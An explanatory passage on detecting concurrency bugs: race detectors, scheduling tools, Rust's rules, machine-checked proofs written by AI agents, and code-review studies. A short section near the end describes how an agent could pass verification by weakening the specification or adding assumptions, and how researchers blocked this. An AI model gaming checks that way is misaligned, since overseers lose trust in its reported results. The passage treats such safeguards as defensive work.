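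The same condition explains why a happens-before detector can be wrong. If A writes x and then sets a flag, and B reads the flag and then writes x, all without locks, the detector reports races on both the flag and x. The race on the flag is real, but if B writes x only after it has seen the flag set, the two writes to x can never collide. Researchers have proved that happens-before detection is reliable only for the first race it reports in a run. Some later reports may disappear once a programmer fixes the first race.

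Finding every race that a recorded run implies is slow. The complete version of Sulzmann and Stadtmüller's method takes time proportional to the square of the record's length, so a record ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to analyze. They also offer a faster version that can miss some races. With more than two threads, both versions can report races that could not happen. A more thorough analysis can still help, because the usual happens-before analysis misses races that are detectable in the run it observed, as Roemer, Genç and Bond point out in *SmartTrack*.

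### How accurate is ThreadSanitizer?

ThreadSanitizer is a race detector that comes with LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools, and relies mainly on happens-before. The usual benchmark for such tools is DataRaceBench, a collection of about 200 small programs. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *DataRaceBench V1.4.1 and DataRaceBench-ML V0.1*. Each program is labeled by whether it contains a race, and the racy ones also have the conflicting pair of lines marked. In one racy program, two threads each protect their work with a named critical section, which acts as a lock, but the names differ, so both threads can run their sections at the same time.

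Shim, Mahmud and Jannesari (2025), in *Data Race Satisfiability on Array Elements*, tested ThreadSanitizer on 55 of these programs. About 73 percent of its reports were correct (a precision of 0.731), and it found about 61 percent of the races, or roughly 19 out of 31 (a recall of 0.613). These figures are averages over five runs, and Shim and colleagues warn that results may differ from run to run. They were also testing their own tool, which handles only races on array elements, and they chose the 55 programs to suit it.

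Shastri, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HMTRACE*, used a nearly complete and newer version of the collection, with 104 racy programs and 104 clean ones. They compared ThreadSanitizer with two other dynamic detectors:

| Tool | Races found in one run | Races found in 20 runs | False alarms | Precision in one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreadSanitizer | 89 | 91 | 64 | 0.58 |
| Archer | 76 | 76 | 2 | 0.975 |
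| HMTRACE | 69 | 71 | 0 | 1.0 |

ThreadSanitizer found a larger share of the races than in the other study (86 percent in one run) but was worse at avoiding false alarms. The two groups used different sets of programs, and Shastri and colleagues ran theirs on a smartphone, so we can't assume that either study's figures hold for other programs or devices.

ThreadSanitizer probably raised so many false alarms, though its method is supposed to be precise, because DataRaceBench consists largely of OpenMP programs. OpenMP lets programmers split a loop among several threads by adding a line above it, and it has its own ways of making threads wait, which ThreadSanitizer does not fully recognize. Archer, an extension of ThreadSanitizer that supports OpenMP, raised two false alarms instead of 64. Programs that use ordinary threads and locks should therefore produce far fewer false alarms than the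 DataRaceBench programs did.

Shastri and colleagues' own tool, HMTRACE, uses a feature of some recent ARM processors. These processors can attach a small tag to each 16-byte piece of memory and to each pointer, and stop the program when a pointer's tag doesn't match the tag on the memory it points to. Since the processor does most of the checking, HMTRACE slowed programs by only 4 percent on average.

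Repeating the tests made little difference. ThreadSanitizer found two more races by the fifth run and none in the next 15. For these programs, the remaining misses seem systematic, so running the detector again would not help. The programs are small and self-contained, and a single run covers most of their code. In a large program, where a test executes only some of the code, recall could easily be lower.

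### The cost of watching

ThreadSanitizer works by adding a call to its own code before nearly every memory access, which turns a single instruction into dozens. Its official documentation describes slowdowns of 5 to 15 times as typical. Paznikov, Schwarz and colleagues (2025), in *Instrumentation Optimization for Practical Dynamic Race Detection*, measured it on current software:

| Program | Slowdown |
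|---|---|
| FFmpeg (video processing) | 2.8× |
| SQLite (database) | 5.4× |
| Redis (in-memory database) | 6.2× |
| Memcached (cache server) | 8.5× |
| Chromium (web browser) | 9.6× |
| MySQL (database) | about 10× |

Memory use also grows. In Shastri and colleagues' tests, programs under ThreadSanitizer needed nearly seven times as much memory as usual.

To limit this, ThreadSanitizer keeps only four records of past accesses for each eight bytes of memory. When all four are in use, it replaces one more or less at random to record a new access. It can therefore miss a race even when both accesses occur in the run, if the record of the first is replaced before the second occurs.

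Many of the checks are unnecessary because the accesses cannot race. For example, the data may belong to a single thread, or the program may not have started a second thread yet. Paznikov and colleagues changed the compiler to detect these cases and leave out the checks. This removed up to 91 percent of the checks and made programs under ThreadSanitizer run up to 1.9 times as fast. The speedup was only 14 percent on a standard browser benchmark, so Chromium would still be about eight times slower than normal.

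A tenfold slowdown is worthwhile if the detector finds in one run what ordinary testing would take 10,000 runs to find. It is harder to accept for a test suite that already takes hours, or for a server with real customers. The slowdown can also change the program's behavior. Shastri and colleagues give the example of a web server whose connections time out.

### What these detectors cannot see

All dynamic detectors can analyze only code that ran. Flanagan and Freund state that precise detectors may miss races that occur only when the program takes a different path. If no test makes a payment fail, for example, no dynamic detector will find a race in the code that handles failed payments. Predictive analysis has the same limit, because it can reorder recorded steps but can't add steps that never happened.

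The other main limit is that race detectors miss bugs that don't fit the definition of a data race. The bank deposit that takes its lock twice contains no data race, so Eraser's candidate set never becomes empty, the vector clocks show every access in order, and no valid reordering puts two conflicting accesses side by side.

This gap matters because a programmer can remove a data race without fixing the fault behind it. *Fray* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Java program of about 20 lines that properly synchronizes every access to shared data. Depending on the order in which its two threads run, the program finishes normally, hangs forever or ends with a wrong value. So even if a race detector finds no unordered accesses in the runs it monitors, the program may still handle concurrency incorrectly.

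### Choosing the order

To find faults like the deposit, a tester has to see the program produce a wrong result, which means making the threads run in the bad order. Controlled scheduling does this by letting a testing tool, instead of the operating system, choose which thread runs. The tool pauses all the threads but one, lets that thread run to the next point where a switch could matter, and then picks the next thread. It can record its choices and replay them exactly, which makes a rare failure repeatable.

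The tool must still choose among an enormous number of orders. CHESS, a Microsoft tool from the 2000s, searched them systematically using context bounding, which Musuvathi and Qadeer had developed. It first tried the orders in which no thread is interrupted, then those with one interruption, then those with two. Two threads with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, but only 182 of these involve two interruptions or fewer, and Musuvathi and Qadeer's nine bugs appeared within that limit.

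A model checker goes further and tries to explore every state the program can reach. Java Pathfinder, which Huang and colleagues used to grade AI-written programs, does this by simulating the Java virtual machine, the software that normally runs Java programs. It can save the whole program's state, follow one choice to the end, then return and try another. If it finishes, it has covered every order in which the threads' steps can run for that input, which no amount of ordinary testing can guarantee. But the number of states grows so fast that the tool often has to stop early. The simulation is also slow, and it fails on programs that use library functions nobody has written a substitute for.

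### Random priorities, with a guarantee

A simple alternative is to pick the next thread at random at every step, but this rarely triggers some bugs. If a failure needs one thread to complete 20 steps before the other takes its first, and each thread is equally likely to be picked, the chance of triggering it is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

Probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), which Burckhardt, Musuvathi and two colleagues published in 2010, makes far fewer random choices. It gives each thread a random starting priority and always runs the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something. At a few randomly chosen steps, it gives the running thread the lowest priority. In the example with 20 steps, one particular thread only has to start with a higher priority than the other, which happens half the time.

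The method guarantees that each run will expose a given bug with a probability of at least

1 / (n · k^(d−1))

Here n is the number of threads and k is the total number of steps across all threads. The bug's depth, d, is the smallest number of ordering requirements ("this step comes before that one") that are enough to cause the failure. The failure with 20 steps has a depth of 1. The lost update in the counter has a depth of 2, because A must read before B writes and B must read before A writes.

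The formula multiplies the chances of meeting each requirement for the bug to appear. For a bug of depth 1, it is enough for the thread that must run late to get the lowest priority, which has a 1/n chance. Each further requirement needs a priority change at one particular step out of k, which adds a factor of 1/k. PCT makes d − 1 such changes, so the tester has to choose d in advance.

With two threads, 1,000 steps and a depth of 2, the guaranteed chance of seeing the failure is 1/(2 × 1,000), or 1 in 2,000, per run. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 6,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. The runs are independent here because the tool makes new random choices for each one, and the load on the machine no longer matters. On one small benchmark program, Li and colleagues' tool completed 14,800 runs in ten minutes. At that speed, 6,000 runs take about four minutes.

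The tester needs many more runs for longer programs and deeper bugs. With 100,000 steps instead of 1,000, the tester needs 600,000 runs. With the original 1,000 steps but a depth of 3, the tester needs about six million. Most of the bugs that Lu and colleagues collected depended on the order of no more than four memory accesses, so their depth was small. The guarantee also assumes that the test's input can trigger the bug and that the test checks for the wrong result. In the deposit example, someone has to write a test that makes two deposits at once and checks the total.

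### What Fray found

Li and colleagues argue that researchers have had good search methods for years, but few research tools could run real software. Their tool, Fray, works on ordinary Java programs. It leaves the program's locks in place and adds a second layer of locks that only Fray can open, so that only one thread runs at a time.

Fray normally switches threads only where they synchronize, for example at a lock. This is enough if the program has no data races, because threads then can't affect each other between those points, and the order of their steps makes no difference. Li and colleagues therefore advise developers to run a race detector first.

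Li and colleagues compared Fray with Java Pathfinder and with rr, a Linux tool that records and replays programs and can shuffle the priorities of their threads. The test set was 53 programs with known concurrency bugs, and each tool searched at random for ten minutes per program. Fray found 46 of the bugs, Java Pathfinder 27 and rr 26. Six of the seven bugs Fray missed were data races, which it isn't designed to find. On the part of the test set where the researchers could measure speed, Fray slowed programs by a factor of about 3 and Java Pathfinder by more than 30.

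They then ran Fray on 2,664 existing tests from three mature projects: Kafka Streams, which processes streams of data, the search library Lucene, and Guava, Google's library of general-purpose code. Developers run these tests regularly and expect them to pass, but 371 of them could fail under Fray. Li and colleagues traced the failures to 18 bugs. The projects' developers had confirmed 16 of these and fixed 12 by the time the paper came out. At least eleven of the 18 were atomicity or order violations, which are also the most common types in the studies of human mistakes.

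The search method made a large difference:

| Method | Tests that failed | Separate bugs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Fray, random choice at every step | 291 | 11 |
| Fray, PCT with a depth of 3 | 323 | 9 |
| Fray, partial-order sampling | 363 | 17 |
| Fray, selectively uniform random walk | 368 | 11 |
| rr, shuffled priorities | 5 | 2 |

Partial-order sampling starts with random priorities, as PCT does, but draws new ones whenever threads compete for the same resource. The selectively uniform random walk weights its choices by how many events of interest each thread has left. PCT found fewer bugs than plain random choice despite its guarantee, which is a minimum for the worst case and doesn't mean PCT will do best on typical bugs. But PCT was the most effective method tested in an earlier comparison that Li and colleagues cite, so the ranking seems to depend on the programs.

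The number of failing tests overstates the problem somewhat. With partial-order sampling, 204 of the 363 failures involved waits with a time limit. Fray treats such a wait as if it could end at any moment, even if the limit is ten seconds and the other thread needs a millisecond. These failures are possible in principle, but some developers were unwilling to fix such unlikely bugs.

One of the Kafka bugs had been in the code for about four years. A function checked whether a data stream was already closed, then began to close it in a separate step. If two threads ran the function at the same time, the second could try to close a stream that the first had just finished closing. This was not a data race, because the variable was a type that threads can safely share. The project already had tests that could trigger the failure, but the threads had never run in the order that caused it. Only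 partial-order sampling found the bug within the ten minutes. The developers then discussed possible fixes for more than a week before settling on a redesign.

Fray helped Lucene's developers understand a failure they already knew about. A test had failed now and then since February 2024, but they could not reproduce the failure, and several attempted fixes did not work. Fray gave them a recording that reproduced it every time, which they used to find and fix the cause about six months after the first report.

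### Simulating several machines

Fray controls the threads of one program, but the AWS outage came from copies of a program on separate machines. Deterministic simulation testing applies the same idea to such systems. The developers of FoundationDB, a database that spreads its data over many machines, popularized the method. They run the whole system in a single process, with a simulated network, disks and clock. One random number chosen at the start determines every delay, lost message and crash, so anyone can repeat a failure by reusing the number.

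With simulated time, a simulator can also impose a rare delay, like the one behind the AWS outage, thousands of times a night. But it would expose that fault only if the simulation included the clean-up of old plans and a check for an empty address record.

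## What can be ruled out without running the program?

A tool that examines code without running it can cover every line, including code that no test reaches, such as a handler for failed payments. It may also show that a certain kind of fault is absent, which no number of clean test runs can do. The weakest such tool is a static race detector, which searches ordinary code for data races. Compilers for some languages go further and reject code that contains a data race. A machine-checked proof is stronger still and can rule out any fault that someone has described exactly, but it takes far more work.

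### Searching code for data races

Checking every interleaving is infeasible. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018) calculate in *RacerD* that a tool checking a billion interleavings per second would need 3.4 million years to cover two threads of 40 instructions each. RacerD, the static race detector they built at Facebook for Java programs, doesn't examine interleavings at all.

It goes through each method (Java's word for a function) and writes a short summary of it. The summary lists the data that the method reads or writes. For each access, it notes whether the method holds a lock, whether it runs on the app's main thread, and whether the data is still private to one thread. RacerD then compares the summaries in pairs, and reports a race if two accesses meet all of these conditions:

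- Both use the same name for the data, and neither thread has the data to itself.
- At least one of them is a write.
- At least one of them happens without a lock.
- At least one of them can happen outside the main thread.

Blackshear and colleagues illustrate this with a pattern from a real Android app, in which several methods share a count:

| Method | Thread | Holds the lock? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Writes the count | main | yes |
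| 2. Reads the count | main | no |
| 3. Reads the count | any other | yes |
| 4. Writes the count (added later) | any other | yes |

The first three methods are safe together. Methods 1 and 2 both run on the main thread, so they can't overlap, and the lock keeps 1 and 3 from overlapping. Method 4 takes the lock but method 2 doesn't, so the two can race, and RacerD reports this.

The summaries record how many locks a method holds, but not which ones, so RacerD misses races in which two threads protect the same variable with different locks. Eraser catches this mistake. RacerD also misses races in which two parts of a program reach the same data under different names. Blackshear and colleagues deliberately accepted such gaps. In early 2016, they had set out to prove the complete absence of races, and expected to need about two years for a proof of concept and more time to make it convenient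 for developers. Later that year, engineers converting part of Facebook's Android app to use several threads asked for help, and the team decided that a tool that quickly found many real races would be more useful.

### What happened at Facebook

RacerD commented automatically on each code change that a developer submitted for review. Analyzing the whole Android app took 130 minutes, but RacerD handled more than half of all changes in under 12 minutes because it could reuse its summaries of unchanged code. In six months, developers dealt with more than 2,500 of its warnings. The paper's abstract describes all of these as fixed, which slightly overstates the result. Developers changed the code to avoid a race in hundreds of cases, but in hundreds of others they only added a note to the code about which threads use it.

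Developers fixed 50 percent of the reported issues before committing the change. Some of the rest may also have been real, since a developer may fix a problem later or leave it to the team that owns the code. To estimate the false alarm rate, Blackshear and colleagues compared this fix rate with that of another of their tools, which in theory never raises a false alarm but had a fix rate of only 70 percent. From the 20-point difference, Blackshear and colleagues guess that about 20 percent of the reported issues were false alarms. They call the true rate unknowable in practice, because it was not unusual for a programmer and a reviewer to spend hours on a warning and still not know whether the race was real.

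RacerD's developers knew of only three races that had slipped past it into production during the conversion, all because of errors in the tool that they later corrected. The low number surprised them, and they note that other races may have gone unnoticed. The tool had been in use for little more than a year, while the average concurrency bug in the Linux kernel takes almost three and a half years to surface, so the count is weaker evidence than it seems that RacerD misses few races.

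### Why static tools make mistakes

A better tool could make fewer errors than RacerD, but none can avoid them altogether. *Context-sensitive synchronization-sensitive analysis is undecidable* (Ramalingam, 2000) proves that no algorithm can always finish with the right answer while both matching every return from a function to the call that led to it and accounting exactly for how locks and waiting restrict the order of the threads' steps. Without that matching, an analysis can confuse one use of a function with another. The limit applies even to the simplest questions, such as whether a program can ever reach a particular line.

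This result still allows a tool to be right about many programs, but for some it has to miss a fault, raise a false alarm or stop without an answer.

RacerD's designers preferred to miss some races. By contrast, the tool described in *Sound Static Deadlock Analysis for C/Pthreads (Extended Version)* (Kroening, Poetzl and colleagues, 2016) misses no deadlocks in C programs, though it raises some false alarms. It proved a large number of programs free of deadlock. The guarantee covers only programs whose behavior the C standard defines. A data race makes a C program's behavior undefined, so someone has to rule out data races before relying on the guarantee.

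Bora, Das and colleagues (2019), in *LLOV*, measured the trade-off on OpenMP programs, in which several threads share the work of a loop. Their tool, LLOV, checks whether one pass through the loop uses data that another pass writes. If no pass does, the order of the passes can't matter and the loop is free of data races, whatever the number of threads or the size of the input. They tested it on 116 small programs from an early version of DataRaceBench:

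| | LLOV | ThreadSanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Programs analyzed | 91 | 116 |
| Races found | 48 | 57 |
| Races missed | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms | 5 | 55 |
| Race-free programs correctly passed | 36 | 2 |

LLOV needed 44 seconds for the whole collection. On the 61 programs that all the tools in the study could analyze, LLOV and ThreadSanitizer each found 42 of 43 races, with 2 false alarms for LLOV and 16 for ThreadSanitizer. The comparison favors LLOV, because ThreadSanitizer doesn't fully support OpenMP and because Bora and colleagues ran the dynamic tools at least 35 times per program and counted any race reported in at least one run. LLOV also skipped 25 programs it couldn't handle.

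Of the 38 programs in which LLOV found no race, 2 had one. In both, the race was between two separate regions of the code, and LLOV examines each region on its own. On a version of the collection in Fortran, a language common in scientific computing, 7 of the 26 programs in which LLOV found no race had one. A clean result from LLOV is therefore good evidence but not a guarantee. The tool also doesn't support OpenMP's locks and similar mechanisms, so it is of little use for programs whose safety depends on them.

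The bank deposit that takes its lock twice gets past static race detectors too, because it contains no data race.

### A language that rejects data races

A static race detector has to analyze whatever code programmers write, whereas Rust, an alternative to C and C++, restricts what they can write. Every value has one owner at a time, which can lend it to any number of readers or to a single writer, but never to both at once. A data race requires a write and another access at the same time, so the compiler prevents data races by enforcing this rule before the program runs.

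The basic rule would be too strict for threads that need to share changing data, so Rust has special types for that purpose and two markers, Send and Sync, that control which types may cross from one thread to another. The Rust Book's *Extensible Concurrency with Send and Sync* explains that a type is Send if a program can safely hand its values to another thread, and Sync if several threads can safely refer to the same value at once. The compiler works out the markers automatically. For example, a type made entirely of Send parts is also Send.

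The following program breaks the rule:

```rust
use std::rc::Rc;
use std::thread;

fn main() {
    let total = Rc::new(5);
    let copy = Rc::clone(&total);
    thread::spawn(move || println!("{copy}"));
    println!("{total}");
}
```

An `Rc` lets several parts of a program own one value. It counts the owners, and the program releases the memory when the count reaches zero. Here the fifth line stores the number 5, the sixth adds a second owner, and the seventh passes that second owner to a new thread, which prints the number. The compiler rejects the seventh line with the error that the `Rc` "cannot be sent between threads safely". The Rust project keeps a similar program, *rc-not-send.rs*, among the compiler's own tests to make sure it always rejects such code.

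The error matters even though the program only prints a number, because `Rc` counts its owners with an ordinary unprotected counter, which can lose an update. The count may then reach zero too early, and the program would release the memory while a thread is still using it. This is a use-after-free, one of the more dangerous faults a program can have. `Rc` is therefore not `Send`, and neither is any larger structure that contains an `Rc`.

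Rust provides `Arc`, which does the same job as `Rc` but updates its count in indivisible steps. The program compiles with `Arc`, but it still has a race condition. A Rust program ends when its main thread does, even if other threads have work left, so this one sometimes prints two numbers and sometimes only one.

### What Rust still allows

Rust's *Data Races and Race Conditions*, a chapter from an advanced guide, says that safe Rust has no data races but can still have other race conditions and deadlocks. The more introductory Rust Book puts it less carefully, saying that once code compiles, it will run on several threads without the elusive bugs of other languages.

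In the bank deposit example, a Rust lock would contain the balance, so a programmer couldn't forget to take the lock before reading it. But the compiler would still accept the faulty version that takes the lock twice, because each access is locked. Atomicity and order violations made up more than 90 percent of the non-deadlock bugs in the kernel study. Rust would prevent the ones that involve a data race, but not ones like the deposit bug, which only breaks a rule the compiler was never given.

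Rust also lets programmers mark a block of code as `unsafe`, which allows them to do things the compiler can't verify, such as handling raw memory addresses. They must then make sure the code is safe themselves, and by convention they explain why it is safe in a comment. Operating systems and low-level libraries need such code. Elsewhere, a team can tell the compiler to reject unsafe blocks in its own files, although the libraries it uses may still contain some.

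The Linux kernel includes some Rust code, and an unsafe block in that code led to the first entry for Rust kernel code in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws. The kernel project's notice, MITRE's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), describes a race in the Rust version of Binder, the part of Android's kernel that lets programs communicate with each other. Binder keeps certain items in a linked list, in which each item stores the addresses of its neighbors. A thread that removes an item has to change those addresses, and no other thread may change them at the same time.

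The programmers had put the removal in an unsafe block. In a comment, they argued that an item was always either in its owner's list or in no list at all, so a thread that had control of that list could safely remove the item. But another function took the lock, moved all the items to a temporary list, released the lock and then worked through the temporary list. During that last step, the items were in a list that the programmers had not allowed for. If a second thread removed an item then, both threads changed the same addresses and corrupted memory. The programmers fixed this by taking items directly off the original list, one at a time.

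The comment was useful because it gave reviewers a definite claim to check. But the claim was about all the code that might move an item, so nobody could have refuted it by reading only the unsafe block. The fault was in kernel version 6.18 and gone in 6.18.1.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's maintainers, posting as gregkh (2025), said that the bug "just causes a crash" and doesn't let an attacker exploit the corrupted memory. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025), an entry in another database of security flaws, rates it 7.8 out of 10, a score based on an attacker also being able to read and change data. The two assessments conflict, although Kroah-Hartman's reflects closer knowledge of the code. He also noted that the project had issued 159 CVEs for C code on the same day, but that count doesn't show how much safer Rust is, because most of the kernel is in C.

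### How a proof covers every interleaving

According to Rust's guide, preventing race conditions in general is mathematically impossible without controlling the scheduler. No compiler can do it automatically, because it would need a description of what each program is meant to do. But if someone writes that description, a proof can show that the code meets it under every schedule.

The usual method is to find an invariant that every step preserves. Take the counter to which threads A and B each add 1, and suppose that each addition is a single indivisible step. For the purposes of the proof, imagine two more variables, a and b, which start at 0. A's step also sets a to 1, and B's step sets b to 1. The invariant is

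counter = a + b

The invariant holds at the start, since 0 = 0 + 0. A's step and B's step each add 1 to both sides, so it still holds after any number of steps in any order. Once both threads have finished, the counter must therefore be 2.

In the faulty version, reading and writing are separate steps, so B's write sets the counter to 1 more than the value B read earlier. If A has added its 1 in the meantime, the counter is 1 after B's write, but a + b is 2. B's write doesn't preserve the invariant, so the proof fails at that step, which is where the bug is.

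The work of checking an invariant grows with the number of steps in the code, not the number of interleavings. Two threads of ten steps each have only 20 steps to check. The hard part is finding a strong enough invariant, which in real software may have to describe every lock, queue and pointer that the threads share.

Variables like a and b are called ghost state because they exist only in the proof, not in the running program. Verus, a tool for adding specifications and proofs to Rust, uses ghost state, as does Iris, a framework for reasoning about concurrent programs in the proof checker Coq. Researchers have used Iris to prove that important parts of Rust's standard library are safe to use despite the unsafe code inside them. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) says that an expert can spend hours or days proving a single lemma, a small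 intermediate result, in Iris.

### Proofs written by AI

The effort required has kept proofs rare, but AI is quickly reducing it. Kan and colleagues gave Iris lemmas to Claude Code, a general coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.7. The agent could choose its own approach, and a surrounding program, Aria, passed each attempt to Coq, returned any error messages and let the agent try again, up to 30 times. The agent proved all 4,257 lemmas in Iris's four core modules and all 217 lemmas about the safety of Rust library types, including `Arc`, `Rc` and the standard lock. Earlier automatic provers for Coq had proved between 12 and 48 percent of their targets, which were mostly about programs without concurrency.

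Human experts had already proved the Iris lemmas and published the proofs, so the model may have seen many of them in training. Kan and colleagues also tested the agent on 72 less familiar lemmas, which nobody had yet transferred from Coq to an unfinished version of Iris in Lean, another proof checker. It proved all of those too, although the original Coq proofs could have helped.

In *VerusWeave*, Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues (2026) got lower figures on concurrent Rust code. They took working Verus proofs from four open-source projects, deleted parts of them and asked agents to fill the gaps. One source program, `count_to_two`, involves a counter much like the one above. Others implement locks, queues and a memory allocator. The four coding agents all ran on GPT-5.6 Luna and had 20 minutes for each task.

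| Task | Proved |
|---|---|
| One gap in a Verus proof (Ribeiro and colleagues) | 56 to 64 of 75 |
| All selected gaps in a Verus module at once (Ribeiro and colleagues) | 5 to 8 of 17 |
| Core lemmas of Iris (Kan and colleagues) | 4,257 of 4,257 |
| Safety of Rust library types in Iris (Kan and colleagues) | 217 of 217 |
| Lemmas not yet transferred to Lean (Kan and colleagues) | 72 of 72 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 later filled five of the seven single gaps that all four agents had failed to fill, but completed only one of the seven whole modules that were still unsolved. Much of the difference between the two studies probably comes from their conditions. Kan and colleagues' agent worked on one lemma at a time and had 30 attempts, while completing a full module in VerusWeave required several proofs that fit together, and the model had 20 minutes at medium effort. Neither GPT-5.6 Luna nor Claude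 Sonnet 4.6 was the strongest model available by the time the results came out.

Ribeiro and colleagues found that agents that used more resources did not repair more proofs, and that the agent with the lowest average cost per attempt was among the most successful. They don't give the cost in dollars.

AI can also write proofs that a program is faulty. *Mizzle* (2026) presents a logic for this, built on Iris, for part of the OCaml language. A language model flags a possible concurrency bug and then has to prove that the program can go wrong, and a proof checker verifies the proof. The method has certified bugs in unmodified source code. This could help with the problem Facebook's developers had when hours of inspection didn't settle whether a race was real. A proof would show that the bug is real, but failing to find one would leave the question open.

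### Assumptions about memory

A proof holds only if the machine behaves as the proof assumes. The simplest assumption is that all the threads' steps take effect in a single order, which is the same for every processor core. Real cores violate this assumption to run faster. Suppose x and y both start at 0. Thread A sets x to 1 and then reads y, while thread B sets y to 1 and then reads x. In any single order of these four steps, at least one thread reads a 1. On an ordinary PC, both can read 0, because each core may perform its read before its write is visible to the other core.

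Programmers can require the stricter order for particular accesses. This makes the program somewhat slower, but a proof that assumes that order is then valid. Otherwise, the proof has to use a weak memory model, a precise description of which reorderings can happen. Researchers have extended Iris to handle some of these models. But both VerusWeave and *Mizzle* leave weak memory to future work, so the results on AI-written proofs are less informative about code that depends on weak memory.

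### From trusting the author to trusting the specification

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, whether the author is honest, careless or malicious. This is a major advantage in guarding against sabotage, because nobody has to judge the author's intentions or search the code for timing faults.

People still have to trust the specification, which is the statement that the proof establishes. A specification for the bank might require the final balance to equal the opening balance plus all deposits. No proof exists that the faulty deposit code meets this requirement, so an agent could not get the code accepted. But if the specification requires only that the balance never fall below zero, the faulty code meets it, and an agent could supply a valid proof.

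Both teams therefore stopped their agents from changing the specification or other parts of what the agents had to prove. Ribeiro and colleagues' checker rejects any solution that alters the running code, weakens the specification or adds an unproved assumption. Aria blocks new assumptions and checks that every original lemma is still there and unchanged. An agent that could edit the specification might pass by proving something easier, whether from bad intentions or just to finish the task.

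Specifications also usually miss some faults, such as deadlock. Iris proofs normally show that a program never does anything wrong, and a deadlocked program meets that standard because it does nothing. Showing that the program eventually finishes its work takes a separate and often harder proof.

A specification is usually easier to review than concurrent code. The rule about deposits fits on one line, and a reader can judge it without thinking about threads. But someone has to write the specification, and large programs depend on many rules that nobody has written down. An agent could draft those as well, but a person would then have to check for missing rules, which are harder to notice than wrong ones.

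Few programs have proofs of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues found so little public Rust code with them that they had to add teaching examples from Verus. Most of the code that agents write today has no formal specification, so people or other AI systems have to judge it by reading it.

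## How well do human reviewers find concurrency bugs?

Most software teams use code review, in which someone other than the author reads each change before it is added to the program. The reviewer usually sees the new lines next to the old ones, writes comments, and approves the change once the author has dealt with them. A reviewer may know that a bank must not lose money, and so could catch the deposit that takes its lock twice, which race detectors can't. It is hard to measure how often reviewers catch such bugs, because nobody knows how many they miss. The best evidence comes from security defects in Chromium OS, the large open-source project behind the operating system on Google's Chromebooks.

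### Caught and missed defects in Chromium OS

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021), Paul, Turzo and Bosu compared 516 reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. They used a case-control design, which comes from medicine, where researchers compare the pasts of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't.

To find security problems that reviewers had caught, Paul and colleagues searched the comments on 404,878 proposed changes from 2011 to 2019 for 105 keywords, such as "overflow" and "racy". Two of them checked the matching comments by hand. They kept a case only if the reviewer had raised a security problem, the code looked vulnerable, and the code's author had accepted the point, for instance by replying "Oops!" or changing the code.

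They used a different method to find the bugs that reviewers had missed. They took 239 security bugs that the project had already fixed, traced each fix back to the changes that had introduced the bug, and looked up the reviews that had approved those changes.

The table shows some of their 15 categories, with examples of the search terms that could turn up each one:

| Type of defect | Caught | Missed | Share caught | Related search terms |
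|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition | 73 | 10 | 88% | race, racy |
| Other faulty synchronization | 109 | 13 | 89% | deadlock |
| Failure to release a resource | 71 | 4 | 95% | leak |
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 100% | strcpy, strcat |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% | permission, privilege |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% | dangling |

Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can recognize a dangerous function by its name, and can often check the size of a buffer from a few lines. But to know whether memory is still valid, the reviewer has to consider all the code that might have released it, most of which won't be in the change.

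This is plausible, but Paul and colleagues based it on reading the cases and did not measure how much context each defect required. Races also don't fit it well, because a race needs two conflicting pieces of code, which can be far apart. Perhaps reviewers mostly caught races where the two pieces were close together. The faulty deposit, for example, is a few lines in one function, and a reviewer can see the gap between the two locks. In the Linux kernel's Rust code, by contrast, removing a list item looked safe to anyone who didn't know what another function did with the list. The study does not separate these two kinds of race.

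### Why 88 percent is not a detection rate

The 88 percent in the first row depends on how many caught and missed race conditions the researchers collected, so it does not measure how often reviewers catch them. Paul and colleagues began with 591 fixed security bugs and dropped 352 because the repairs had not gone through the project's own review system. If they had been able to keep those bugs, they would have counted more misses and the shares would have been lower, even though the reviewers' performance would have been the same. They still come close to treating the 88 percent as a catch rate when they infer that the project's developers have adequate expertise in multithreaded code.

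The units also differ. The 374 misses come from only 239 bugs, because several changes can contribute to one bug and each change is reviewed separately.

Comparisons between categories are safer. The odds of a catch in the sample are 73 to 10 (7.3) for races and 3 to 62 (about 0.05) for uses after release, a ratio of roughly 150. If the keyword search had found only half of the catches in every category, both odds would be half their true value, but their ratio would still be right. Case-control studies usually report odds ratios for this reason.

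However, that works only if the search found about the same fraction of the catches in each category, and it probably didn't. The keywords included "race", "racy" and "deadlock" but not "use-after-free". The nearest term was "dangling", which programmers use for a pointer to freed memory. If a reviewer wrote that an object "may already be freed here", the search would have missed the comment unless it contained another keyword. The search was therefore more likely to find catches of defects with a familiar name. The misses came from the bug tracker, so finding them didn't depend on keywords. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overlooked some catches but expect no effect on the results, which would be true only if the overlooked ones were spread evenly across categories.

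This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. For use-after-free bugs to have the same odds of being caught as races, there would have to be about 450 catches. The search found three, so it would have had to miss more than 99 percent of them. Access control bugs also suggest that it isn't the full explanation, since the search had several keywords for them and reviewers still missed most of the cases in the sample.

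Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, ran a similar search on four projects from OpenStack, a set of programs for running cloud services, and Qt, a toolkit for building applications. They added "use-after-free" to the keywords. Of the 539 security defects that reviewers pointed out, 210 were races and eight were uses of memory after its release. These counts are weaker confirmation of the gap in Chromium OS than they seem, because the OpenStack projects are written in Python, which manages memory automatically. The study also counted only defects that reviewers noticed, so a small number could mean that the defect was rare. Still, the keywords more likely exaggerated the gap in Chromium OS than created it.

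### Races under another name

A larger problem is that some of the missed use-after-free bugs may also have been races. If one thread frees memory that another is still using, the result is a use-after-free caused by a race.

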